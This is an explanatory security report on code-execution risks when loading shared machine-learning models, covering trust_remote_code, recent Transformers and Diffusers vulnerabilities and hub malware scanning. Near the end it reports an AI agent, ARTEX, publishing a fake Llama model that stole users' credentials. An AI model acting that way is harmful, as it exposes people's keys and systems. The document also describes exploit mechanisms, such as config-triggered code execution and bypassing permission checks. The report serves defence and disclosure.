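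Skops's developers had warned that the library was still under development and might have security problems. An earlier flaw, from 2024, involved a setting named `trusted=True`, which approved every type in a file at once and was used by some of Skops's own tools.

### Why JSON did not make these formats safe

JSON can hold only data such as text, numbers and lists, not a running program, and both Keras and Skops relied on this when they moved away from pickle. But their loaders took text from the file, looked it up as the name of something in Python and called it, as pickle does with its import and call instructions. This lets the file's author choose which functions run, so the file's format makes little difference.

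The safetensors header is JSON, and its loader uses the text only as labels and sizes. XGBoost's loader uses JSON to fill in decision trees. ONNX files name operations, which the loader looks up in a fixed list of mathematical operations. Each format limits what a file can make the loader do, so there is little to check.

Digregorio and colleagues conclude that security depends on how much a format can express. Keras is meant to support any layer a researcher might invent, so its loader has to accept many names, and its developers must find all the dangerous ones before an attacker does. Google's security team took a similar view, writing to Digregorio and colleagues that a real safe mode "in Python for this isn't really possible" and that models are code.

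That last statement fits Keras and Skops, where one file must restore a complete and possibly unusual Python object, but it is too broad for a file that contains only weights. Digregorio and colleagues did not test safetensors, because they covered only methods in the frameworks' official documentation, and they name it as a subject for later research.

### Whether the word "safe" raises trust

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with machine learning, recruiting them through social media and direct contact. They did not tell participants that the survey was about security. Of the 62 people who completed it, 53 had loaded or shared models, and the results cover only those 53. The main field was machine learning or AI for 33 respondents and cybersecurity for 9.

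The participants saw four short programs that load a shared model and rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running each one. They could also explain any discomfort.

| Setting in the program | Average comfort | Worried about arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 (83%) |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 (15%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 (53%) |
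| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 (25%) |

Both increases in comfort are unlikely to be due to chance. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each person's two answers, gave p = 3.14 × 10⁻⁹ for Keras and p = 0.0054 for PyTorch. The effect was large for Keras (0.87 out of a maximum of 1) and moderate for PyTorch (0.42). Of the 53 people, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans its files, such as Hugging Face.

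Four of the nine cybersecurity specialists still worried about code execution with safe mode on, compared with only four of the 44 other people.

The survey shows that people feel safer when such a setting is on, but it is weaker evidence that the word "safe" is the cause. Some extra comfort is justified because safe mode does block one easy attack. Each participant also saw both versions, which draws attention to the one word that differs. A cleaner test would show two groups the same setting, with a different name for each group.

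One comparison suggests that a setting's name affects how people judge the risk. With the protection off, both Keras and PyTorch can run whatever code the file contains. Yet 83 per cent of participants worried about this when they read Keras's `safe_mode=False`, and only 53 per cent when they read PyTorch's `weights_only=False`. Turning off "safe mode" sounds unsafe, while `weights_only` sounds like a choice about what to load. The frameworks differ in other ways, and 53 volunteers are too few to represent the whole field. But if the name is the reason, the word "safe" may also reassure users too much when the setting is on.

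### When the model's code comes from the library

Digregorio and colleagues do not consider weights-only formats a full solution either, because these formats only shift the problem of trust from the weights to the architecture's code. The user still has to get that code from somewhere, and code from an unverified source can do everything a malicious pickle file could.

This is true when a researcher downloads weights in PyTorch and copies the matching model class from a stranger's GitHub page. It is also true when a Hugging Face repository includes its own Python files, which Transformers runs if the user allows remote code.

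That argument is much less convincing for an architecture that Transformers already contains. The user installed the architecture's code before choosing a model, and the code is the same for everyone who has that version of Transformers. Loading another Llama model from an unknown account adds no code from that account. The publisher supplies the weights, some settings and the name of an architecture, and Transformers looks up the name in its own list. In this case the format removes a risk, because a stranger can no longer use the weights to run code on the user's machine.

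Most repositories seem to need no custom code. Siddiq and colleagues found custom Python in fewer than 2 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories they examined. The share may well be higher among models with new designs, which Transformers does not yet support and many people want to try right away.

Two risks remain even with built-in code. First, the publisher's settings pass through a large library, where a bug could let a setting cause harm, much as in Keras. Second, built-in code has sometimes been able to load remote code. Transformers' own code for LightGlue, a network that matches points between two images, could do this until a 5.x release removed the option, according to the notes on DepScope. Users had been loading the model with `trust_remote_code=True`.

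## Does the library stop Python code shipped with a model from running?

By default, Transformers does not run Python files shipped with a model until the user sets `trust_remote_code=True` or answers yes to a prompt. PyTorch Hub's 2025 releases only print a warning unless the programmer requests a stricter check. Neither library examines the code, so a user who gives permission has no further protection from it. In 2026, researchers found flaws that let code run in Hugging Face's libraries without permission, and Hugging Face has fixed them.

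### Why some models need their own code

Early neural networks consisted mostly of standard layers, which a configuration file could describe completely. Siddiq and colleagues explain that newer language models often contain parts that no existing library covers. Examples include a new attention mechanism, which determines how the network relates the words of a text to one another, and a new way of encoding word order. Without the publisher's code, every user would have to write the missing parts.

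Transformers keeps the code for each built-in architecture in its own folder. Hugging Face's *Customizing models* suggests that publishers copy those files and change them. The `auto_map` entry in `config.json` then points to the changed files:

```json
"auto_map": {
  "AutoConfig": "configuration.MyBertConfig",
  "AutoModel": "modeling.MyBertModel"
}
```

When a user calls `AutoModel.from_pretrained`, the library looks up `AutoModel` in this entry. The part before the dot gives the file, `modeling.py`, and the part after it gives the class to take from that file. If the user has allowed remote code, Hugging Face's *dynamic_module_utils.py* handles it as follows in the version from summer 2026:

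1. It downloads `modeling.py`.
2. It reads the file's import statements and checks that the packages they need are installed.
3. It copies the file into a separate cache for Python modules, in a folder named after the commit.
4. It fetches any other files from the repository that `modeling.py` imports.
5. It executes `modeling.py` and takes the class `MyBertModel` from the result.

Step 5 runs all the top-level code in the file, including code unrelated to the class. Before this step, the library computes a SHA-256 hash of the code, but only to see whether the code has changed since the program last loaded it. The library has no expected value to compare the hash with and does not check the code for anything malicious.

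If a package is missing in step 2, the library stops with an error message that includes a `pip install` command. The package names in that command come from the publisher's code, so users should check them before copying it.

### What `trust_remote_code` does

The flag has three states, because leaving it unset differs from setting it to `False`. Hugging Face's documentation gives the default as `False`, but the library prompts the user when the flag is unset and the model has no built-in alternative.

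| Setting | Transformers has its own code for the model | Only the publisher has the code |
|---|---|---|
| Not set | Uses the built-in code | Asks the user |
| `False` | Uses the built-in code | Stops with an error |
| `True` | Can run the publisher's code without asking | Runs the publisher's code without asking |

The prompt gives the address of the repository so the user can inspect it, and ends with "Do you wish to run the custom code? [y/N]". Pressing Enter counts as no. If the code is in a different repository from the weights, the prompt can name that repository too.

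If nobody answers the prompt within 15 seconds, the load fails, so an unattended server won't run the model's code by default. On Windows, which lacks the timer the function uses, the load fails without a prompt.

A program meant to run unattended needs `trust_remote_code=True` in its source code to load a model that ships with Python code. A developer may add the setting once, after looking at one model, and it then applies each time the program runs. If the program takes the model's name from a settings file or a user, the setting also applies to models the developer never saw.

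Once a user allows the publisher's code to run, it can do anything the user's own programs can do. Unless the user pins a revision, this permission also covers later versions of the code.

Hugging Face tells users to set the flag only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. Reading the code is feasible for many models, since the repositories with custom code that Siddiq and colleagues collected averaged fewer than three Python files each (128,487 in total). Recognising a well-hidden attack is harder, and many users are not programmers with security experience.

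### How PyTorch Hub asks

PyTorch Hub's client downloads a GitHub repository and runs its `hubconf.py`, a Python file that builds the model. Users can't load a model this way without running the publisher's code.

The client's `trust_repo` option decides whether to ask first. In the 2025 releases it has four settings:

| Setting | Repository already trusted | Unfamiliar repository |
|---|---|---|
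| Not set | Runs the code | Prints a warning and runs the code |
| `"check"` | Runs the code | Asks the user |
| `False` | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| `True` | Runs the code | Runs the code and remembers the repository as trusted |

In Transformers, `False` blocks remote code, but in PyTorch Hub it prompts the user and runs the code if they agree. If nobody is there to answer the prompt, the program fails. Leaving the option unset in PyTorch Hub is riskier on a server, because the library prints a warning and runs the code anyway.

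PyTorch Hub saves a user's approval to run code, whereas Transformers prompts again on the next call. Saving the approval spares users repeated prompts, which can train them to approve without reading. But the saved approval applies to a name, and the contents under that name can change.

### How common custom code is

Only a small share of models come with custom code, but tens of thousands of repositories contain it. Siddiq and colleagues counted a repository if it had the tag `custom_code` or contained files with names that suggest custom code, such as `hubconf.py` or anything beginning with `modeling_`. They counted every repository for OpenMMLab, a small collection of computer vision projects with its own loading library.

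| Hub | Share with custom code | Number with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

These figures are approximate. A repository counts as having custom code even if its only Python file is a leftover that `config.json` never refers to. Some repositories also appear on more than one hub. OpenCSG gained 4,876 of its repositories with custom code in June and August 2024, a surge that Siddiq and colleagues attribute to a new feature for copying repositories from other hubs.

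On Hugging Face, 64.4 per cent of the models with custom code generate text. New repositories with custom code peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen3. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the peak to those releases, but their only evidence is that the dates match. Many of the adaptations they mention, such as GGUF files, don't need Python code.

### What scanners found in the code

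Siddiq and colleagues then used static analysis, which examines a program's text without running it, to look for security problems. Many Python files in a model's repository, such as old training scripts, never run when a user loads the model. To exclude these files, the researchers started with the files that the library loads first and used a tool called JARVIS to trace which functions call which others. Of the 128,487 files, 67,009 contained code that could run during loading.

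Bandit, Semgrep, CodeQL and YARA scanned those files. Semgrep matches patterns of unsafe code. CodeQL also follows data through the program, for example from a user's input to a system command. YARA searches for signatures of known malware, here using 7,657 rules from public collections. For each tool, the table gives the share of repositories with custom code in which it found something.

| Hub | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
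|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% | 6.98% |
| OpenCSG | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% | 0.39% |
| ModelScope | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% | 6.26% |
| PyTorch Hub | 46.15% | 38.46% | None | 11.53% |
| OpenMMLab | 75.00% | 12.50% | None | 75.00% |

Most of these findings concern careless code, and some are probably false alarms. Besides the many `assert` statements, Bandit reported 10,097 hard-coded passwords on Hugging Face. Bandit identifies passwords partly by variable name, and "token" is one of the words it flags. Code for language models often uses that word in variable names because a token is also a unit of text. The same double meaning may explain much of CodeQL's result, since 98 per cent of its alerts on Hugging Face warned about comparing a secret in a way that leaks timing information.

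On Hugging Face, 24,778 of YARA's matches, or 83 per cent, were for the signature of a 3D graphics format, and most of the other common matches were for signs of virtual machines. Siddiq and colleagues don't regard these as clear evidence of malware.

Semgrep's findings are more serious. On Hugging Face, it reported 1,737 cases of code loading saved objects unsafely, mostly with pickle, and 494 uses of `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. An honest publisher can write such code, but it gives an attacker another means of attack, for example through an extra pickle file that the code opens.

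These counts reveal little about intent. Bandit found problems in 12 of OpenMMLab's 16 repositories, although the project's maintainers review every contribution. Conversely, code that reads a password from the machine and uploads it can consist of ordinary functions that none of the tools flag. The study is therefore good evidence of poor coding habits, but it doesn't show how many publishers are malicious.

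### What the hubs do about it

Siddiq and colleagues also compared the five hubs' safeguards, using documentation and, where available, source code. The table shows the situation in October 2025.

| Hub | Human review before publication | Automatic malware scan | Warnings about code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No | Yes | On the website and from the library |
| ModelScope | No | None documented | From the library, after the download |
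| OpenCSG | Optional moderation | None documented | None documented |
| OpenMMLab | Yes | None documented | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | See below | None documented | From the client |

None of the hubs runs custom code in a full sandbox, an isolated environment that would block its access to the user's files and network. OpenMMLab's review is the strongest safeguard against a malicious upload, but it would be hard to extend from 16 repositories to two million.

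Siddiq and colleagues describe PyTorch Hub as open to uploads from anyone, whereas Jiang and colleagues classed it as gated. The descriptions differ because the studies looked at different parts of the system. PyTorch's staff decide which models appear in the public catalogue, but the client will load any GitHub repository with a `hubconf.py` file, listed or not.

Hugging Face has the most warnings, but the sample code on a model's page contains none about the risks of `trust_remote_code`. If a publisher includes the flag in the sample, a user who copies it agrees to run the model's code without seeing the prompt.

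### What developers think the flag means

Some developers don't realise that the flag lets a stranger's code run. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 discussions on GitHub, Stack Overflow and Hugging Face's forum and found users who thought the flag only let the library load metadata. Others expected it to work the same way for every model and framework.

Many posts were about getting a model to load. Some of Transformers' higher-level functions did not pass the flag on to the part that needed it, so a user could set it correctly and still get an error. Developers were often unsure where to put the flag, and people in that position tend to add it wherever it makes the error go away, without first judging whether it is safe.

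Other developers refused to use the flag, some because of company policies and some because they were entering models in public rankings that prohibit custom code. They copied the publisher's files by hand or edited the library, but this still runs the publisher's code. Several asked Hugging Face to add popular architectures to Transformers itself. That would help more, because users would receive code that the library's maintainers had reviewed.

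The discussions show which misunderstandings exist but not how common they are. The discussions came from searches for the names of the two options, and people who have no trouble rarely post. The researchers found no relevant posts about `trust_repo` on PyTorch's forum.

### Three flaws in Transformers

In 2026, researchers reported three cases in which Transformers did not enforce the permission check. Two of them let a publisher's code run even if the user had set `trust_remote_code=False`.

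Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, published in June, describes the most serious one, CVE-2026-4372. It involved kernels, small programs that speed up calculations on a graphics card. Transformers can download kernels from Hugging Face as Python packages. The flaw combined three weaknesses:

1. Transformers copied every field in `config.json` into its own settings, including fields meant only for internal use.
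2. One internal field selected the code for the attention mechanism and could name a kernel repository. The developers had blocked the public version of this field when reading a configuration, but not the internal version.
3. The library downloaded and imported the named package without asking for permission.

A publisher could therefore run code on the user's machine just by adding a line to `config.json`. The model's own repository needed no Python files, so a user who looked for them would have found nothing suspicious.

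The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only if the optional `kernels` package was installed. That version range comes from Pluto Security, which traced the faulty code to the release that introduced it. This makes it more convincing than the range in OSV's *CVE-2026-4372*, which lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected. Version 5.3.0, released on March 4, 2026, fixed the flaw. It blocks the configuration values and requires consent before loading untrusted kernels, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026).

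Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions over 27 weeks. Far fewer people were at risk, because the `kernels` package had only about 1.7 million downloads in that time. But the machines with `kernels` installed were often GPU servers, which tend to hold valuable data and passwords. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23 per cent of weekly downloads.

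The second flaw, CVE-2026-5241, was in the built-in code for LightGlue, an image-matching network. *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists 5.2.0 as the affected version. LightGlue loads a second model as a component, and Transformers took the value of `trust_remote_code` for that load from the downloaded `config.json`. The publisher could therefore override the user's `False` by writing `true` in the file. A later 5.x release removed the option.

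The third flaw, CVE-2026-80047, is milder because the code still needed the user's permission to run. A repository can include its own text generation method in `custom_generate/generate.py`. Transformers downloaded this file and copied it into the module cache before asking the user, and the copy stayed there if the user said no. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), from a vulnerability centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected. When CERT/CC published the note on September 1, Hugging Face had not released a patch or responded.

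CERT/CC warns that a later, trusted load might run the leftover file. This seems unlikely in ordinary use, because the cache has a separate folder for each repository and commit. An unused Python file is also no more dangerous than those `huggingface_hub` saves whenever a user downloads a whole repository. Still, a user who declines should not have to clear the cache.

The same feature had a worse problem with folders on the user's own disk. Transformers treated them as trustworthy and ran their `generate.py` without permission. This trust was misplaced when the user had downloaded a stranger's model before loading it from disk, as careful users do to verify the files. Hugging Face changed this in June 2026 with *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`*.

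### Three flaws in Diffusers

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, with about seven million downloads a month. Zaban and Shani (2026) showed in *FaceHugger* that it too could run a publisher's code without permission. They work for the security company Zafran, which reported two of the three flaws. A GitHub user named Vancir reported the third, which has three variants.

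Diffusers loaded a model in two stages. The first downloaded the repository and stopped if it required custom code and the user had not set `trust_remote_code=True`. The second read the configuration again from disk, selected a Python file and ran it. The second stage did not repeat the check, so an attacker could run custom code by getting it past the first stage.

| Flaw | Severity (out of 10) | Why the first stage missed the code |
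|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | The two stages had different rules for recognising a custom file, so a file with a certain name counted only in the second |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | The publisher changed the repository between the check and the rest of the download |
| CVE-2026-44513 | 8.8 | The code came from another repository, or the model was in a local folder and skipped the first stage |

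All three flaws affected Diffusers versions before 0.38.0. Hugging Face released that version at the end of April 2026, about six weeks after Zafran's report, and moved the check to the point where the library loads the code. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Diffusers package* also traces Vancir's variants to a check in the download step.

The second flaw is the hardest to exploit. In Zaban and Shani's tests, the gap between the two requests was about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only if the files were not yet in the user's cache. But an attacker with a popular repository can try repeatedly. With 10,000 first-time downloads a day, a brief change to the repository would fall between some user's two requests about once in 29 attempts. Pinning a commit prevents the attack, because both requests then return the same version.

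Of the three flaws, only CVE-2026-45804 results from the gap between two download requests, although Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, attributes all three to it, and Zaban and Shani also treat them all as timing flaws. The other two could have been exploited even if the download had been instantaneous, because the check and the loader looked at different things. Holding every file to one commit would therefore have left those two open.

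Transformers has a related weakness that affects only users who have already given permission. It reads the configuration from one commit but, in some cases, requests the Python code without specifying that commit. Between those two steps, a publisher can replace harmless code with harmful code, then undo the change afterward. The library prints its usual warning about new files but still runs the code. Zaban and Shani write that Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem, but they don't mention a fix. Pinning a commit prevents this as well.

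### Settings that call functions already installed

Libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple had another kind of flaw, involving Hydra, an open-source tool for building Python objects from configuration files. One Hydra function imports any class or function named in a configuration and calls it with the arguments given there. The three companies' libraries passed it settings from downloaded models, so a publisher could name a dangerous function in those settings, much as in the Keras flaws. The companies have since changed their code.

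A check like `trust_remote_code` controls whether Python files from a repository can run, so it would not have helped here. The harmful function was already on the user's machine, as part of Python or an installed package, and the model supplied only its name and arguments.

The Hydra, LightGlue and kernel flaws all arose because libraries treated a stranger's configuration as harmless data. In Diffusers and in the `custom_generate` feature, the developers put the check in the wrong place or left it out for local folders. Both mistakes are easy to make in a large library with many ways to load code, because each way needs its own check. A single check immediately before any downloaded code runs, as Diffusers now has for its custom pipelines, gives developers fewer places to forget it.

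### What happens when the user says yes

In November 2026, an AI agent published a fake Llama model, which is a recent example of what the flag permits. ThreatRoundup, reporting JFrog's research, identifies the agent as ARTEX, which was built for hacking and was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

The repository was called `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`. Llama is a built-in architecture and needs no custom code, but the `auto_map` entry in `config.json` pointed to the attacker's Python files. If a user loaded the model with `trust_remote_code=True`, those files ran before Transformers read any weights. The code collected passwords and keys from the program's environment, and the access token that Kubernetes gives a running program.

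The code then uploaded what it had found to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face. Blocking all outside connections except those to Hugging Face would not have stopped this. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that load models download from the hub but not upload to it.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and published its own OpenAI key and database password, the first credentials stolen. Its second model, `mistral-7b-utterance`, contained the code but no weights.

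The first model also contained the attack in two other forms, one in pickle files and one in the chat template. PyTorch 2.6 and later versions block those pickle files by default, and Transformers processes chat templates in a sandbox that blocks the template attack. For a user with up-to-date software, only the attack in the Python files could work, and it needed the user's permission. The request for permission was a warning sign, because a genuine Llama model would have loaded without it.

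## Does the library act on the hub's malware scans?

`huggingface_hub` downloads a file without requesting its scan result, and Transformers, which downloads through `huggingface_hub`, doesn't appear to request it either. If Hugging Face's scanners have flagged a file, the model's page shows a warning, but a program that requests the model by name gets the file without one. A few tools look up the scan results through the hub's API and refuse flagged models.

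### What Hugging Face scans for

Hugging Face scans a repository's files each time someone commits a change, using several scanners.

| Scanner | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program | Known malware in any file |
| Picklescan | Dangerous imports in pickle files |
| Secret scanning | Passwords and keys that a publisher has left in a file by mistake |
| Guardian, from the security company Protect AI | Known ways to attack through pickle, Keras and other model formats |
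| JFrog's scanner | Code inside model files, which it analyses for harmful behaviour |

ClamAV can take a few minutes to scan a file, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Cisco has agreed to provide an updated version of ClamAV with detection built for AI files. In *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, Carreira and Quintero announced a separate partnership that continuously checks more than 2.2 million public Hugging Face repositories against VirusTotal's malware database.

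ClamAV does not detect pickle attacks, so Hugging Face also runs Picklescan. It reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and lists the functions the file would import. A file that imports `exec`, which runs text as Python code, is suspicious.

Protect AI's Guardian and JFrog's scanner look more closely at model formats. Guardian compares files with a catalogue of known threats, and outside researchers earn bounties for reporting new ones, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI. JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds before raising an alarm, because code in a weight file is not always malicious. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog says this is meant to reduce false alarms.

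Secret scanning mainly protects publishers. The website shows the results of the other scans as a badge on each file, and for pickle files it also lists the imports and highlights suspicious ones. The overall label is the most severe result from any scanner. A missing badge can mean that the scan is pending or has failed. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that the import check is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves users to decide whether a file is safe.

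Clients for most other hubs, including Kaggle Models, PyTorch Hub and ModelScope, have no scan result to consult, because those hubs document no scanning.

### What the client does with a flagged file

In the 1.x code from summer 2026, the metadata that `huggingface_hub` requests before a download does not include the scan result, and `hf_hub_download` has no option to refuse flagged files.

The function that downloads whole repositories works in a similar way. An older version, shown in Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub._snapshot_download*, gets a list of file names from the hub and passes each one to `hf_hub_download`. It does not request the security information that the hub can include in the list.

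The library therefore downloads a flagged file like any other. Hugging Face's documentation describes warnings on the website but no block on downloads. As an example of the warnings, it links to a public repository, `mcpotato/42-eicar-street`, that contains flagged files.

Trail of Bits, which makes a competing pickle scanner, also criticises this arrangement in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025). The firm describes the warning as a small tag beside the file and writes that people who download models have "little to no protection" from malicious files. That is fair for someone who opens a downloaded file with Python's standard pickle loader, but too strong for users of up-to-date versions of Transformers and PyTorch, which open safetensors files first and restrict pickle.

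### How a program can look up the result

In the forum thread *Is there any way to get model scan results*, a user who downloaded models from the command line asked how to see the results first. The reply pointed to the `expand` option in `huggingface_hub`, which adds security information to a list of files. For a single file, the call looks like this:

```python
from huggingface_hub import HfApi

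files = HfApi().get_paths_info(
    "some-user/some-model", ["pytorch_model.bin"], expand=True)
print(files[0].security)
```

The option is off by default because it creates more work for the hub. With it on, the hub returns 50 files per page instead of 1,000, so listing a repository with 200 files takes four requests instead of one. The hub also provides a scan summary for the whole repository. *aiha 0.0.4*, an unofficial Rust client documented on Docs.rs, has a field for this summary and gives `containsInfected: False` as an example.

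LocalAI, a program for running models locally, uses the scan summary in a script that updates the hashes in its model catalogue. Before the script records a new hash, it requests the repository's scan result and stops if the reply contains `hasUnsafeFile: true`. This protects people who install models from the catalogue, as long as the scan has finished. If the reply has no `hasUnsafeFile` field, the script treats the model as safe.

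Cloudsmith sells a private proxy, a server that fetches models from Hugging Face for an organisation's developers. Its sample policy uses the opposite default, rejecting every model that Hugging Face's scan has not marked "SAFE", including those with no scan result. The check happens before the file reaches a developer's machine and works with an unmodified client library.

### Why scanners report such different numbers

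The two best-known counts of dangerous models on Hugging Face differ by a factor of several hundred. Zhao and colleagues made one by running their tool, MalHug, on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The other comes from Protect AI.

| | MalHug | Protect AI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Three months, published in 2024 | Up to April 2025 |
| Scanned | More than 705,000 models | 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories |
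| Reported | 91 malicious models | 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models |
| Share of models | 0.013% | 3.7% |

MalHug also checked 176,000 datasets and found nine with malicious loading scripts, Python files that Hugging Face's dataset library ran by default at the time.

Most of the difference probably comes from what each scanner counts. Protect AI includes files that are merely suspicious, such as a Keras model with a Lambda layer, whatever the layer does. MalHug requires more evidence:

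1. It extracts code from the model file or the dataset's script.
2. It looks for functions that attackers often use. The list includes some very ordinary ones, such as Python's function for opening a file, so a match proves little.
3. It traces how data moves through the code, a method known as taint analysis, to see what those functions are used for.
4. It compares the result with patterns of known attacks, such as stealing browser passwords or giving an outsider control of the machine.

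Zhao and colleagues argue that scanners that check only imports and function names miss attacks and flag harmless files, so they added the last two steps.

Protect AI also covers more formats than MalHug. Its *4M Models Scanned* lists new checks for archives that write files to the user's disk and for backdoors in TensorFlow's SavedModel format, neither of which MalHug was built to find. The figure of 352,000 is the number of issues, not models, and averages nearly seven per flagged model. A file that stays in a repository through several versions may be counted more than once.

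MalHug's number probably underestimates how many malicious models there are, since it searched only some formats, and Protect AI's is almost certainly far too high.

### A test with eleven files

With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues tested its scanners by uploading files that exploited the flaws they had found in Keras and Skops, along with a few ordinary Keras models for comparison. Each harmful file only opened a command prompt. The flaws had been public for several weeks, so the scanners' makers had had some time to respond.

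Of the four scanners, ClamAV and Picklescan did worst. ClamAV reported no issue in any of the 11 files, as expected of a general antivirus program. Picklescan labelled all of them "not a pickle", including one that was. It decided whether to examine a file's contents from the extension, and it flagged the same file when the researchers gave it a more usual one.

| Uploaded file | Harmful? | Protect AI | JFrog | Label on the website |
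|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, function posing as a layer | Yes | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras, reuse of internal functions | Yes | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
| Keras, harmful Lambda layer, HDF5 format | Yes | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, harmful Lambda layer, `.keras` format | Yes | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops, two files with different flaws | Yes | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
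| Pickle file with a Skops extension | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, harmless Lambda layer, two files | No | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, no Lambda layer, two files | No | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Four of the seven harmful files got the label "Unsafe", two got "Safe", and one got no label because JFrog's scan never finished, even after a second upload. Two of the four harmless files also got the "Unsafe" label. JFrog's report on them mentioned malicious code, but their Lambda layers did nothing.

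Using several scanners helped because Protect AI and JFrog each missed attacks that the other caught, and the website showed the more severe result. But it therefore also showed JFrog's false alarms.

The "Safe" label on the two Skops files is the worst result in the test. Neither scanner supported the format, but the website labeled the files "Safe" because no problem had been found. A client that relied on this label would have opened both files. A "Not scanned" label would have been accurate, and a program could have handled it differently from "Safe".

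Eleven handmade files cannot show how often the scanners fail on real uploads. Most of them also used new kinds of attack, which are harder to detect than the pickle attacks that make up much of the known malware.

### Attacks and versions that the scans miss

Real attackers have also got past the scanners. In a 2025 case known as nullifAI, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious PyTorch models on Hugging Face that Picklescan had not flagged. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* quotes ReversingLabs researcher Zanki, who blamed Picklescan's reliance on a list of dangerous functions. Such a list cannot keep up as attackers find dangerous functions that are not on it.

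A scan can miss even a function that is on the list. An advisory from GitLab describes a flaw, CVE-2025-10157, in which Picklescan compared some names too strictly and passed dangerous files as safe.

A list of permitted functions would be stronger, because the scanner would flag any function not on it, but it would produce more false alarms for unusual models. Hugging Face's documentation proposes such a list for PyTorch weight files, and PyTorch's restricted loader already uses one on the user's machine.

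Some files may never get a full scan. In the forum thread *ClamAV*, a user reported that ClamAV could not scan files above 2 gigabytes and asked how Hugging Face handles larger ones. Many weight files exceed that size. Hugging Face may have a way around the limit, but in its documentation it says only that it scans every file.

Protect AI's coverage also has gaps. Its page for one small public model, *sikaro / repo_name*, lists five versions as "Never scanned". This matters to anyone who pins a revision, because a scan of the newest version doesn't cover an older one with different files.

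Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, examined 24 models that other people had fine-tuned from a popular sentiment classifier. Protect AI had flagged the original classifier for a pickle file that could run code. Only four of the fine-tuned models had switched to safetensors. Most had not been scanned, but several of those that had been scanned triggered warnings about pickle imports.

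Scanning also did not stop the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter, which Hugging Face removed only after HiddenLayer reported it. Either the scanners missed the malicious script or the repository stayed up despite a warning.

### How many projects use flagged models

Many developers use models that Protect AI has flagged. Nguyen and colleagues took 16,977 flagged models from the company's public database in January 2026 and searched GitHub for their names. They found 3,757 of them (22.1 per cent) in 5,040 repositories. The sentiment classifier alone had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories.

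The researchers then analysed 1,156 non-test Python files that used flagged models. None of the recurring patterns in this code included checking where the model came from or whether it was safe. Some programs passed a flagged model's name to the library together with `trust_remote_code=True`.

These figures show that warnings on a website have little effect on code that is already written. However, the 5,040 projects may not all be in danger. Nguyen and colleagues treat Protect AI's flags as correct, and a flag may concern a file that the program never opens, such as a pickle file stored beside safetensors weights.

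The flagged model that appears most often on GitHub is a tiny image generator that Hugging Face publishes for testing software, which 350 repositories mention. Another flagged model is YOLO11, a widely used object detector from Ultralytics with 100 fine-tuned versions. Both flags are much more likely to be false alarms, or to reflect ordinary pickle files that could in principle run code, than to indicate attacks.

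ClamAV also raises alerts that may be false. In *Problems with automatic virus scanning using ClamAV*, a user reported that it had flagged a file of tabular data split from a larger table, and asked how to remove the flag.

### Whether the client should block flagged files

Blocking every flagged model by default would stop far more harmless models than malicious ones. If MalHug's rate of one malicious model in about 7,700 applied to the 1.41 million repositories that Protect AI scanned, about 180 of them would be malicious. Protect AI flagged 51,700. Even if those included every malicious model, the client would block more than 280 harmless models for each malicious one. MalHug missed some kinds of attack, so the true ratio may be several times better, but most blocked models would still be harmless. With so many false alarms, users would soon turn the check off.

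A more useful check would look up only the scan result for the file the library is about to open, at the same commit. The library could refuse to open a file rated unsafe unless the user overrides the block, and print a warning for one rated only suspicious. Some good models would still need the override, such as those with harmless Lambda layers in Digregorio and colleagues' test. But a user who opens a pickle file with an old version of PyTorch currently gets no warning, even if the hub has identified the file as malware.

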